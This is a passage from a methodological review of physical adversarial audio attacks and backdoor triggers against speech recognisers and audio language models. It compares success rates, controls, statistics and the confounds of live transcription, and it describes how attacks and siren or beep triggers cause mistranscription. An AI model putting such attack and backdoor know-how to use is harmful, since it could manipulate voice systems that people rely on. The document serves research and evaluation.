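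Walls and a wooden partition blocked the path at 20 of the locations. The paper's summary gives an average success rate of 85.5% in "most" such settings, and the detailed results show a rate above 85% at 11 of the 20. In one corner of the building, fewer than half of the characters were correct. The better-sounding version failed every time at more than half of the blocked locations, and its best rate at the others was 25%.

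The phone also made a large difference. At 3 metres, the better-sounding version worked nearly every time on an iPhone 8 and a Samsung Galaxy S7 but only about half the time on a cheaper Nexus 5X, a drop that a test on one good phone would not have shown. The improved version did better on the Nexus, working about 65% of the time from 5 metres.

Louder background noise also made the attack less reliable. The researchers played the attack at 75 decibels, louder than ordinary conversation. The better-sounding version succeeded about 85% of the time with background music at 45 decibels, but only about 60% of the time with music at 50 decibels.

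Fifty volunteers compared the altered recordings with the originals. They noticed a difference in about 90% of the altered recordings, but in almost all of those they heard no change in the words. They then judged single recordings without knowing which were altered. They accepted 20% to 42% of the altered recordings as originals, depending on the version, compared with 89% of the real originals. Yakura and Sakuma's test lacks a baseline like that 89%, which makes it clear that listeners could often tell something was wrong.

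### Two tests without echoes

The Metamorph researchers first experimented in an anechoic chamber to isolate the effect of the equipment. They played examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method through a high-quality loudspeaker to phones half a metre away. Every transcript contained wrong characters, which they attribute to the uneven frequency response of the phones' microphones. In an office at 8 metres, the examples never worked.

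The chamber removed echoes and most of the noise but not the change in timing, which Dörr and colleagues found can defeat such examples on its own. The microphones may well have contributed, but this experiment can't separate the two causes.

Szurley and Kolter did all of their playback in an anechoic chamber. When given the audio as files, the software had transcribed their adversarial versions of all 100 recordings as "open the door". In the chamber, they placed the microphone at several distances from one loudspeaker and ran three tests at each sound level. Between 60 and 70 decibels, they report average word error rates of 3.0 or 4.0, depending on how the software chose the text.

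The paper's formula divides the number of errors by the number of words in the target, so a rate of 3.0 for a three-word phrase means nine errors. If the reported figures are simply counts of errors, they still equal or exceed the number of words in the target. In either case, playback through one loudspeaker at these levels failed, although the paper concludes that the attacks were "effective" over the air.

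The more successful test used two loudspeakers 10 centimetres apart, one for the speech and one for the perturbation, with the microphone about 15 centimetres away. The transcript matched the target exactly in three of four trials when the software used a language model to correct unlikely words. Without the language model, the average word error rate was 5. Because the language model favours common phrases, it may have helped to complete "open the door", and it would probably help less with a more unusual target phrase.

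The chamber removes the effects of a room, so a test there can't show whether the attack would work in a real one. But Schönherr and colleagues go too far in dismissing such a test as equivalent to feeding the file directly to the recogniser. The equipment and the timing still change the signal, and Szurley and Kolter's own examples did much worse in the chamber than as files.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

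The table puts the experiments side by side. For Metamorph, it gives the improved version with a clear path.

| Experiment | Recogniser | Distance | Rooms | Plays | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CommanderSong* | Kaldi | 1.5 m | One meeting room | Not given | Each correct word | 60–96% |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m | One meeting room | 10 per file | Exact phrase | 100% for one chosen file per clip and phrase |
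| Szurley and Kolter, two loudspeakers | DeepSpeech | 0.15 m | Anechoic chamber | 4 | Exact phrase | 3 of 4 |
| *Metamorph* | DeepSpeech | 0.5–8 m | One office building | 100 per file and location | Exact phrase | 100% up to 5 m, 90% at 6 m, 50% at 8 m |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | 1–6 m | Laboratory and three rooms | 5 per file | Files with an exact transcript | 0 to 5 of 20 |

Metamorph may have been far more effective than the attack by Schönherr and colleagues, but the two results don't establish this because they count different things. In the laboratory test at 0.42 seconds with the longest echoes, their attack fully succeeded on two of 20 files, or 10%. But the error rate of 33.3% means at least two-thirds of the target words were right, so the same recordings would score at least 67% under the rule in *CommanderSong*.

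This problem affects a comparison in *Metamorph*, which lists *CommanderSong* with a success rate of 78%, next to 90% for its own attack. The 78% matches the average of the six word-based rates in *CommanderSong*, whereas the 90% counts complete phrases. *Metamorph* also lists Yakura and Sakuma at 80%, although they report 100% for their louder files and 60% to 90% for the quieter ones over the loudspeaker.

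The papers don't measure loudness on a common scale either. *CommanderSong* and Yakura and Sakuma calculate the signal-to-noise ratio over a whole recording. Schönherr and colleagues calculate it for short segments and average the results, so quiet passages count as much as loud ones. *Metamorph* measures how much the mel spectrum has changed.

Yakura and Sakuma's comparison with *CommanderSong* looks fairer because both attacks used the same Owl City song and the same model of JBL loudspeaker. Their attack worked with a quieter perturbation, but this doesn't show that their method is better, because their microphone was only a third as far from the loudspeaker, their phrases were shorter and their recogniser was different.

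Ettenhofer and colleagues tested one version of their attack in their office and measured a word error rate of 74.8% against the target, close to the 74.0% that Schönherr and colleagues measured in theirs. They write that such results are comparable only "to a minimal extent", because the recogniser, recordings, loudspeaker, microphone and room all differed. To rank the attacks fairly, someone would have to play them all in the same room, through the same equipment and to the same recogniser, with equal limits on loudness.

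### Playback tests on newer recognisers

DeepSpeech and the Kaldi recognisers in these experiments belong to an earlier generation. It is less clear whether newer models are harder to attack over the air, because most of the recent tests are smaller and use other kinds of attack.

The strongest recent result for forcing a complete transcript comes from Liu and colleagues, who reached a success rate of 89.5% with a sound played just before the speech. Protopopov altered the recording itself, as the older studies did, and succeeded in only four plays in ten. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise. He stopped trying to make it quieter when 10,000 rounds of the search took more than two days and each further step needed many more rounds.

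The attack by Liao and colleagues still worked after playback, but it aims only to cause errors, which is an easier task. In their test, the phone faced the loudspeaker and the volume stayed the same. They leave other rooms, devices and distances to future work.

Other teams have tested different systems. *Whispering Under the Eaves* reports a playback test on three commercial voice assistants, with ten examples per method, each played three times. Success fell with distance. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses adversarial music to attack speech translation systems. The researchers mixed in human speech, echoes and noise while searching for the adversarial music, and ran physical tests with a consumer loudspeaker, a microphone and an iPhone 12.

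*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) reports a more carefully controlled version of Szurley and Kolter's two-loudspeaker test. The attacker must first plant a backdoor in the model, a weakness that makes it fail when a particular sound, the trigger, is played. The researchers first played speech and trigger together through one loudspeaker a metre from the microphone. They then used two loudspeakers on opposite sides, each a metre away, and adjusted the volume to keep the total level at the microphone the same. The word error rate was at least 80% in both arrangements, though the attack had a stronger effect when the model received the files directly.

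## Controls and statistics in a playback experiment

Transcription errors after playback can come from the attack, the playback itself or the recogniser's ordinary mistakes, so a word error rate of 80% doesn't show how much damage the attack did. To separate these causes, an experimenter also needs a clean-playback control, in which the unaltered speech is played and recorded in the same way. Not every study has one. Protopopov, for example, played each altered file ten times but reports no playback of the original speech.

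### Four ways to test the same sentence

In a complete design, the experimenter tests both clean and altered speech, giving each file directly to the recogniser and also playing it aloud. The table uses the invented noisy-room example from the discussion of direct tests and assumes that the recogniser makes no mistakes on the clean file.

| | Clean speech | Altered speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
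| File given directly | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Played and recorded | 25% | 36% | 11 points |

The difference in the bottom row is the attack's effect over the air:

attack effect over the air = word error rate (altered, played) − word error rate (clean, played)

Playback removed almost two-thirds of the attack's effect, even though the result for the altered audio rose from 30% to 36%. Comparing only those two figures would suggest that playback strengthened the attack, and treating the 36% alone as the effect would overestimate it more than threefold.

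All four cells need the same sentences. Alternating clean and altered plays also helps, because a fan that starts halfway through the session then affects both equally. The paper should give both error rates as well as the difference, because the attack can add few errors when the clean rate is already high. For example, Dörr and colleagues' clean recordings had about half the characters transcribed wrongly in most cases.

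In a targeted attack, scoring the clean recordings against the spoken words shows whether the recogniser works in that room at all. The same recordings can also be scored against the attacker's target to find how many target words turn up by coincidence.

If an attack changes only one word, the overall word error rate can understate its success. *GhostWord* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a recogniser replace a particular word with another. In a small office, with the loudspeaker about 1.5 metres from the microphone, the attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on the MMS recogniser. The word error rate rose only from 19.8% to 31.6%, since most of each sentence was unaffected. The most useful control is to play the same speech without the trigger and count how often the target word appears.

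### Two studies with clean playback

Liao and colleagues played their 100 sentences over the air, both clean and altered. The word error rate was 7.45% for the clean versions and 78.23% for the altered ones, so the recogniser worked well in the room and the attack raised the error rate by 70.8 percentage points.

On files the effect was almost identical, at 70.7 points (4.75% clean and 75.43% altered). But the file test used different speech, so the four figures don't form a true two-by-two comparison. Playback may have weakened the attack without reducing the measured effect, because the sentences played in the room may have been easier to spoil.

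This attack also needs a control for its own processing, because rebuilding the voice could cause errors by itself. Liao and colleagues checked this by removing the part of the search meant to cause errors. The error rate on files fell to 6.6%, so rebuilding adds only about two points to the clean rate. Volunteers who transcribed the altered audio got 5.47% of words wrong, which shows that the speech was still intelligible.

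Liao and colleagues call the playback test preliminary and list the small number of speakers among its limitations. Their description of the setup omits the distance and the loudspeaker model, so other researchers could not repeat the test exactly.

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* reports a more complete comparison, using the same 204 recordings in every condition. The trigger was a one-second siren. The backdoor works only in a model the attacker has tampered with, so the results are weak evidence of how well adversarial examples survive playback. The method is still worth copying because the researchers also tested an untampered model.

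| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, played | With trigger, direct | With trigger, one loudspeaker | With trigger, two loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 11.22% | 15.30% | 13.77% | 25.11% | 24.84% |
| Tampered | 11.46% | 16.56% | 99.88% | 80.71% | 82.74% |

For the tampered model, the trigger added 88 points on files and 64 to 66 points after playback, so about three-quarters of the effect remained. Playback alone added only 4 or 5 points.

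The untampered model has no backdoor, so the trigger can affect it only as ordinary noise. That effect was 2.6 points on files but almost 10 points after playback. Subtracting it leaves 54 to 57 points due to the backdoor. The researchers require a trigger to have little effect on an untampered model. They confirmed this on files, but the trigger met the requirement less clearly after playback.

To save labour, the researchers played audio aloud only for speech recognition and tested eight other tasks on files. They also found that retraining the whole model on at least 80 hours of labelled speech worked as a defence, reducing the error rate with the trigger to below 20%.

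### Attack or ordinary noise?

Any added sound can cause errors, so an attack should do more damage than random noise of the same strength. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, using Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model that can answer sound as well as transcribe it.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is 1 when a model assigns its text a probability of 1 and rises as that probability falls. An attack counted as successful if its perplexity was higher than that of 99% of clean recordings. By this definition, about 1% of clean recordings would also count as successful attacks.

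On 2,000 short clips given directly to the model, the louder adversarial noise succeeded on 62.75% and random noise of similar magnitude on 17.15%. More than a quarter of the apparent successes might therefore have happened with any noise of that strength. For the quieter adversarial noise, the rates were 15.45% and 5.65%, so more than a third of its apparent successes might have happened anyway.

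The researchers also played random and adversarial noise through a laptop's loudspeaker and recorded each, together with speech, on a phone. The average perplexity was 1.0 without added noise, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with adversarial noise.

An even closer control keeps the same sounds and changes only their order. The researchers who built the siren backdoor also made one triggered by a beep followed by a bark. On files, the tampered model's error rate was 81.9% with the beep first but only 12.5% with the bark first. Ordinary noise can't explain that gap. An experimenter could test an adversarial perturbation similarly by playing it backwards, which preserves its power and frequencies but should destroy its effect.

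### How much ten plays can show

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, by Yakura and Sakuma, reports files that succeeded in ten out of ten plays. The true success rate, the share of successes over a very large number of plays in the same conditions, could still be well below 100%. A file with a true rate of 69% would succeed ten times in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). By the usual convention, 69% is therefore the lower end of the 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

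The table applies the same method, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, to results from several playback experiments.

| Result | Experiment | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 plays | Yakura and Sakuma, one chosen file | 69–100% |
| 4 of 10 plays | Protopopov, best file | 12–74% |
| 0 of 10 plays | Protopopov, no room simulation | 0–31% |
| 3 of 4 plays | Szurley and Kolter, two loudspeakers | 19–99% |
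| 2 of 20 files | Laboratory test with the longest simulated echoes | 1–32% |
| 100 of 100 plays | *Metamorph*, one nearby location | 96–100% |

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, in which p is the measured rate and n the number of plays:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). For ten successes in ten plays, it gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty. For 2 in 20, it gives −3% to 23%, although a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such formulas on simulated evaluations of language models. Even with 100 test questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

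Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper–Pearson somewhat too wide. The Wilson interval is 72–100% for 10 successes in 10 plays and 3–30% for 2 in 20. The small number of plays matters much more than the choice between these methods.

Counting only successes also discards information. Protopopov's file with room simulation succeeded in four of ten plays and the file without it in none, which is weak evidence that the simulation helped. If it made no difference, four successes in 20 plays would all fall in the same group of ten about 9% of the time. In the same plays, the two files differed much more clearly in word error rate against the target, which was 9% with room simulation and 87% without.

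### At least once in five plays

Some experimenters play a file several times and count it as successful if any play works. This can make an unreliable attack look much better. If each play has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent plays is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

The researchers played each file five times, so the laboratory result of 2 files in 20 may count every file that worked at least once. If so, and if all the files were equally likely to work, the result would fit a success rate of only about 2% per play.

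An at-least-once rate is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can repeat the sound unnoticed, perhaps in a looping video, but a poor one for an attacker who has only one chance. A paper that reports this rate should also give the number of plays and the success rate per play.

### Choosing the best of 500 files

Yakura and Sakuma chose from 500 candidates for each clip and phrase. They reported the one with the quietest perturbation among those that succeeded in all 20 plays, ten through the loudspeaker and ten by radio.

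If all 500 candidates had a true success rate of 85%, each would have a 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%, chance of succeeding in all 20 independent plays, so about 19 would do so by luck. The experimenter could report any of these as a file that always works.

Real candidates vary in quality, and some of the later, louder ones may well have had true rates close to 100%. But choosing the quietest file with a perfect score favours lucky files, because a quieter file that scored perfectly by chance is chosen over a slightly louder, more reliable one. The interval of 69–100% does not account for this selection.

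The remedy is to choose a file first, then estimate its success rate from new plays only. At their experiment's pace of about 13 seconds per play, another 20 plays would take less than five minutes. A file with a true success rate of 85% would succeed on all 20 again only 3.9% of the time.

Attack settings also need to be chosen separately from the test. Liao and colleagues chose the settings for each attack on separate recordings, using a model that the attacker could access, and did not use results from the target models or defences.

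### Repeated plays of one file

Playing 20 files five times each produces 100 results, but they give less information than playing 100 different files once each. Five plays of one file share the same speech and perturbation, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If every file either always works or never does, the 100 plays give no more information than playing each of the 20 files once.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analyses the same problem for language models that answer each question several times. For n files with K plays each, the formula becomes

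variance of the average = (variance between files + average variance within a file ÷ K) ÷ n

Suppose the files' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The variance between files is then 1/12, and the average variance between plays of the same file is 1/6. With 20 files played five times each, the standard error, which measures how far the average success rate is likely to be from the truth, is 7.6 percentage points. Treating the 100 plays as independent would understate it at 5.0 points. Unlimited plays of the same 20 files would reduce the error only to 6.5 points, whereas playing 100 files once each would reduce it to 5.0. Adding files is therefore more useful for judging a method than replaying the same ones, although extra plays do help in judging a single file.

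In the office test by Ettenhofer and colleagues, two of the 50 recordings seem to account for 20 of the 42 successes. Treating the roughly 500 plays as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Miller's formula for grouped data, which allows plays of the same recording to succeed or fail together, gives at least 2.7. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from this formula are too narrow when there are few groups, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

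Rerunning a model with a different random seed doesn't create a new recording. Sadasivan and colleagues recorded 25 speech samples over the air and ran each through the model with four random seeds, producing 100 outputs. The seeds changed the model's word sampling but not its input audio, so the test is closer to 25 independent observations than to 100.

Test sentences can also be related, for instance because they share a speaker. Researchers often estimate an interval for a word error rate with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test sentences and measures how much the rate varies among them. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) describes a version that draws whole groups of related sentences instead. In simulations with strongly related sentences, the ordinary bootstrap produced intervals less than half as wide as they should have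 been. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) extends the method to cases where the groups must be inferred from the data.

The playback test by Liao and colleagues used three speakers, so a bootstrap by speaker has only ten distinct samples, too few for a useful interval. The 71-point effect is far too large to be explained by the choice of sentences, but its size for other voices is uncertain. Similarly, playing a file in one office, however many times, can't provide an interval for other offices.

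One kind of dependence helps the experimenter. Difficult sentences tend to produce errors in both their clean and altered versions, so subtracting the clean result from the altered one for each sentence removes some of the variation. In Miller's formula for paired results, a correlation of 0.5 between two sets of scores with equal variance halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one-third, but the formula gives one-half.)

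### Missing files and mismatched volumes

Some altered files are never played, often because the added perturbation made them clip. Leaving them out of the count can raise the reported success rate. If 4 of 20 files clip and 4 of the remaining 16 work, the success rate is 25% of the files played but only 20% of the files made. The missing files probably had the loudest perturbations, so the rest aren't typical. A paper should report both rates and, in any comparison with clean playback, also leave out the clean version of each missing file.

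Failed searches raise the same problem. Including them seems to have roughly tripled the average error rate in the simulated tests by Ettenhofer and colleagues.

Volume can distort the comparison between clean and altered speech. Adding a trigger as loud as the speech doubles the total power, an increase of 3 decibels. To keep the total level at the microphone constant, as in the siren test, the researchers would have had to turn the speech down by up to 3 decibels wherever the trigger played.

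For playback they also made the trigger as loud as the speech, whereas their file tests normally used a trigger with a tenth of the speech's power. Either choice could explain why the trigger harmed the untampered model more after playback. It is safer to keep the speech at the same level in the clean and altered recordings and let the total level rise. The problem is negligible for quiet perturbations, because a perturbation 20 decibels below the speech raises the total by only 0.04 decibels.

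The signal-to-noise ratio can also change between the file and the microphone. Yakura and Sakuma calculated it from the file, and it was 9.3 decibels for their Bach clip with the target "hello world". They confined the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 hertz, but the cello in the clip also produces much lower notes, which a small loudspeaker reproduces weakly. If the loudspeaker lost half of the music's power and none of the perturbation's, the ratio in the room would be 6.3 decibels, and listeners there would hear a louder perturbation relative to the music than in the file.

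Researchers who report a signal-to-noise ratio at the microphone should also specify what counts as noise. In the siren test, the room measured about 60 decibels when nothing was playing and about 80 during playback. The played sound was therefore roughly 20 decibels above the room noise, but these figures aren't enough to work out how loud the trigger was compared with the speech.

### What a playback paper should report

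For equipment, Wang and colleagues set a useful example. They give the prices of their loudspeakers (about $50, $90 and $300) and phones (about $310 to $900), the distance and angle between loudspeaker and microphone, and the type of room. Besides these details, a reader needs:

- error or success rates for clean and altered speech, both direct and played, using the same sentences, and for random noise of the same strength
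- the comparison text for each word error rate, and the exact rule for counting a success
- the number of files, speakers, rooms and plays per file, with an interval that treats repeated plays as a group
- how the researchers chose the files and settings, and results from new plays made after that choice
- the number of files that failed or that the researchers left out, with the reasons
- the levels of the speech and the room noise at the microphone, and the ratio of speech to perturbation both there and in the file

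## Why live transcription is hard to test

In most playback experiments so far, researchers recorded the sound first and gave the recogniser the finished recording. Live captions, dictation and call transcription use a streaming recogniser, which produces text while the speech is still arriving. Streaming adds software that can change the result. In live speech, a person also says each sentence only once, either with the attack or without it.

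### From microphone to live text

The device sends audio to the recogniser in short chunks. Google Cloud recommends 100-millisecond chunks for its transcription service, because longer ones add delay and shorter ones are less efficient. A voice activity detector, a small model that separates speech from other sound, marks where speech starts and stops. OpenAI's standard detector marks the end of speech after a period of silence. A more advanced version also estimates whether the speaker has finished, so it waits longer after an "uhhm".

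A live recogniser has to produce text before it has the whole sentence. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The model provisionally transcribes each chunk of audio together with a little of the sound that follows. When the software detects the end of the utterance, the model transcribes all of it again and replaces the provisional text. In an example from Google Cloud, the screen shows "tube", then "to be a", then "to be", and finally "to be or not to be".

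Whisper works on 30-second segments, so developers have to adapt it for live use. *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (2023) describes one method, which reruns the model whenever new audio arrives and confirms only the words that two successive runs agree on.

Live transcription is usually more accurate when the recogniser waits for more audio. *Contextual Biasing for Streaming ASR via CTC-based Word Spotting* (2026), a paper on recognising rare names and terms, compares chunks of 160, 560 and 1,120 milliseconds. A boundary between chunks can split a word in two, and the longest chunks gave the fewest errors. OpenAI's guide *Realtime transcription* lists five delay settings for the same reason. An attack tested at the shortest delay could look stronger only because the recogniser had less audio to work with.

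### Software before the model

Automatic gain control and noise suppression, which can disturb even a playback test, are often on by default in live use. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) note in *When De-noising Hurts* that operating systems often apply noise suppression or echo cancellation even when no one has requested it. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a live system for one man's impaired speech. When the system was not trained on audio from his phone, its performance fell by more than 27%. The researchers attribute the drop to the iPhone's aggressive noise suppression during streaming.

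Google Cloud advises customers to turn off gain control and noise reduction and to avoid compression that discards part of the signal. A tester who follows this advice gets a cleaner experiment, but most people on video calls have never looked at those settings.

Echo cancellation stops the other people on a call from hearing their own voices come back. The device has a copy of the signal it sends to its loudspeaker, so it can estimate how that sound will reach the microphone and subtract it. If a tester plays the attack from the same laptop that is making the call, the software may remove much of it, and the test will understate how well the attack could work from a separate loudspeaker. The test can also overstate the attack, because some cancellers turn the microphone down while the loudspeaker is playing, and the tester may wrongly attribute the missing words to the attack.

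Call software compresses the audio before sending it. Compression can remove a quiet perturbation, but it also damages the speech, so it can raise or lower the error rate. Some systems send almost nothing during pauses, and the receiving end fills them with artificial background noise. This could remove a perturbation that sits mostly in the gaps between words, as in *Producing adversarial audio*. Lost packets leave short holes in the audio, which the receiver fills with an estimate of the missing sound. If the connection happens to be worse during the attacked calls, the extra errors will look like effects of the attack.

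### Where the chunks begin and what came before

Dörr and colleagues showed that adding less than 50 milliseconds of silence can make a targeted attack fail. In a live test nobody controls the starting point, so an attack fitted to one alignment will do worse than it did when tested as a file.

The starting point also affects ordinary speech. Li and Ray (2026), in *mu-bench*, tested commercial services on 4,270 short utterances from phone calls and added one or three seconds of silence to the beginning. Depending on the service, this changed 18% to 38% of the transcripts. The share of utterances with a serious error moved by at most 2.1 percentage points, so most of the changes were harmless or cancelled out. (They seem to have sent complete files, so the effect of chunk boundaries in a live stream could differ.)

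Random starting points mainly make the results more variable, so an effect is harder to detect. They bias the results only if they differ systematically between attack and clean trials. For example, an attack sound that begins just before the person speaks may switch the speech detector on early. The detector may then catch a first word that it would have cut off in a clean trial, which would make the attack look weaker than it is.

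Processing that depends on the preceding seconds causes a similar problem. A noise suppressor needs time to estimate the background, so an attack that starts with the speech may do more damage in its first second than it would a minute later. A short test would then overstate the effect of continuous noise. In a longer session, gain control or noise suppression that has adapted to the attack may still affect the next, clean sentence, which raises the clean error rate and hides part of the attack's effect. Alibaba's streaming model can also use earlier transcripts as context, so a wrong word from an attacked sentence can influence a clean one.

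*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven live dictation systems, using a new session for every clip. A new session clears the recogniser's memory but may not reset the phone's sound processing, so a live test on a phone also needs a pause between trials.

### Noise suppression can hide an attack or imitate one

In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) measured how much a denoiser protects DeepSpeech. Their attack predicts a disruptive sound from the last two seconds of speech. To compare it with white noise and with an offline attack that uses the entire recording, they added each sound to audiobook recordings. Both attacks accounted for the denoiser. The table gives word error rates against the spoken words, with the loudness of each sound relative to the peak of the speech.

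| Added sound | Relative amplitude | No denoiser | With denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| White noise | 10% | 47.1% | 12.2% |
| Predictive attack | 0.8% | 80.2% | 47.0% |
| Offline attack | 0.8% | 100.9% | 28.0% |

The denoiser cut the error rate of the offline attack by more than 70 points, so a phone with a similar filter could make a strong attack look weak. It also removed nearly all the damage from white noise. This complicates using white noise as a control, because noise that was as strong as the attack at the microphone may be much weaker when it reaches the recogniser.

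Noise suppression can also make an attack look stronger by damaging the speech. Chondhekar and colleagues ran a denoiser on 500 mock medical consultations, with and without added noise, and transcribed the output with four modern recognisers. Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and recording condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With loud background noise, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%.

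That denoiser is designed to make speech sound better to people, and it may harm transcription unusually badly. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) tested a denoiser fast enough for live use on distant recordings of meetings and dinner parties. Denoising raised the error rate from 30.0% to 32.4% for the meetings and from 64.1% to 67.0% for the dinner parties.

An attack sound could cause errors merely by making the noise suppressor remove some of the speech. These errors would still affect the user, but a fan or a passing lorry might cause them too, so they would be little evidence that the recogniser itself is vulnerable to adversarial audio. The best control is ordinary noise with a similar spectrum, sent through the same software.

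### Speech that never reaches the recogniser

A voice activity detector that discards audio can cause more transcription errors than many attacks do. When Mansoor and colleagues put one in front of Whisper, the error rate for whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Someone who saw only the transcript could easily conclude that Whisper can't transcribe whispers or, in an attack experiment, that the perturbation had stopped Whisper from transcribing the speech.

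The attack can also affect the detector. Continuous noise may keep the detector on after the person stops speaking, so the segment doesn't close and the final text arrives late or not at all. The detector may also pass pauses to the recogniser, and Whisper sometimes invents text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Each invented word raises the error rate, but ordinary noise might have had the same effect.

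Live speech detection and transcription make errors even without an attack. *SigmaCollab* (2025), a dataset of people working with a live assistant, used a common speech detector and the smallest English version of Whisper. The detector missed some speech and mistook other sound for speech, and these errors together amounted to 12.4% of the speaking time. The average word error rate was 20.2%.

OpenAI's guide recommends counting empty, truncated and delayed transcripts separately from the word error rate. An empty transcript can result from the attack or from a dropped connection, so discarding all of them can understate the attack's effect, and scoring them all as 100% wrong can overstate it.

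### Which version of the text counts?

A streaming recogniser may produce several transcripts of the same words, and whether an attack succeeded can depend on which one is checked. The newest words are the least reliable. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, built a live translation system that transcribes the latest stretch of speech again with every chunk, so its newest words can still change. Their reliability analysis suggests that a cautious setting would hold back words from the last quarter of a second.

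Scoring provisional text is likely to raise the error rate even without an attack. This matters little if the clean trials are scored the same way, but comparing provisional text under attack with final text from clean speech overstates the attack's effect.

Scoring only the final text, as Mansoor and colleagues do, suits dictation, where the user sends the finished message. It may understate the harm in live captions, which people read before the corrections arrive, or in a voice assistant that acts on early text. Google Cloud's *StreamingRecognitionResult* includes a stability score, which estimates how likely the provisional text is to stay the same, and an app can hold back words with a low score. In *Analyzing the Quality and Stability of a Streaming End-to-End On-Device Speech Recognizer* (2020), holding back low-scoring words made the text change less often but raised the average delay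 from 1,243 to 1,474 milliseconds. The same attack could therefore appear on screen in one app but not in another that uses the same recogniser.

If a ten-second sentence goes through 20 provisional versions, a tester who searches all of them for a targeted attack's phrase gives the attack 20 chances to succeed. A short target such as "stop" might turn up by accident, so the tester should search the clean trials the same way. The tester should also decide beforehand which version counts.

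### Recognisers that change between trials

Li and Ray also sent every utterance twice without changing anything. The two transcripts differed for at most 0.3% of utterances on three services, 20% on ElevenLabs and 45% on OpenAI. The rate of serious errors again barely changed, by at most 0.4 percentage points.

In the silence test, adding silence changed about 37% of OpenAI's transcripts. Sending the same request again changed more than that, so the silence may have had no effect of its own. For Google, 18% to 20% of transcripts changed with added silence and almost none changed without it, so the silence was clearly responsible.

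Random variation doesn't favour either condition, but it makes a single before-and-after pair almost worthless. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) compared different prompts for the same model on oral-history recordings, then repeated some of the transcriptions. For one OpenAI model, the difference between prompts was smaller than the difference between repeated runs.

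Model updates are more dangerous because they affect every later trial in the same way. If a tester collects the clean speech on Monday and the attacked speech on Thursday, an improvement to the model on Wednesday will make the attack look weaker, and a fault will make it look stronger. The model may keep the same name after an update. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) used a Deepgram component under the name "latest", which could later refer to a different version, so the researchers recorded the version it referred to in June 2026.

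### Speakers who hear the attack

People tend to raise their voices in noise, which is known as the Lombard effect. Louder speech is easier to pick out from the perturbation, so the attack looks weaker than it would against a recording of the same person speaking normally. But a strange sound can make people hesitate, repeat themselves or turn towards the loudspeaker, which can add transcription errors and make the attack look stronger. Which effect is larger depends on the person and on how noticeable the attack is. Chiquier and colleagues compare the sound of their attack to a quiet air conditioner, which most people would probably ignore.

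Even with a script, testers can't be sure which words were spoken. The reader in the study by Mansoor and colleagues departed from the script in 85 of 106 messages, and 4.2% of the words differed. If the attack's noise distracted the reader and doubled that rate, scoring against the script would attribute about four extra percentage points of error to the attack, even if the recogniser had transcribed every word correctly. A live test therefore needs a careful transcript of what each person said, preferably made by someone who doesn't know which trials included the attack.

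### The missing comparison

The confounds above would be easier to deal with if the tester could see what the recogniser would have written without the attack. A recording can be transcribed both ways. *Hearing the Unspoken*, for example, adds its perturbations to recorded speech and compares the transcripts with and without them. A live utterance happens only once, so if the person speaks during the attack, there is no clean transcript to compare. If they repeat the sentence, the timing, loudness and emphasis will differ, and they will probably have had a little practice.

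The tester can only compare averages over different utterances, and these can mislead badly. In the study by Mansoor and colleagues, one person read 73 messages in a quiet room and 17 different messages with a fan running. All eleven systems had lower error rates with the fan on. Whisper's rate was 8.3% in quiet and 6.5% with the fan, and Gemini's was 6.9% and 2.5%. The fan almost certainly didn't help, because the messages were different, and the researchers say that this was not a test of noise. The same kind of comparison could make an attack appear to improve the transcript.

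### How many live trials are enough?

Assigning utterances to the two conditions at random makes the averages comparable, but only with enough trials. The usual approximation is

trials per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ rise)²

Word error rate varies between utterances, so detecting a small rise caused by an attack takes many trials. Suppose the standard deviation between utterances is 8 percentage points, and the tester wants to limit false alarms to 5% and have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Detecting an 8-point rise then takes about 16 trials with the attack and 16 without, while a 3-point rise takes about 112 of each.

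| Rise to detect | Trials per group, standard deviation of 8 points | Trials per group, standard deviation of 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 16 | 63 |
| 5 points | 41 | 161 |
| 3 points | 112 | 447 |

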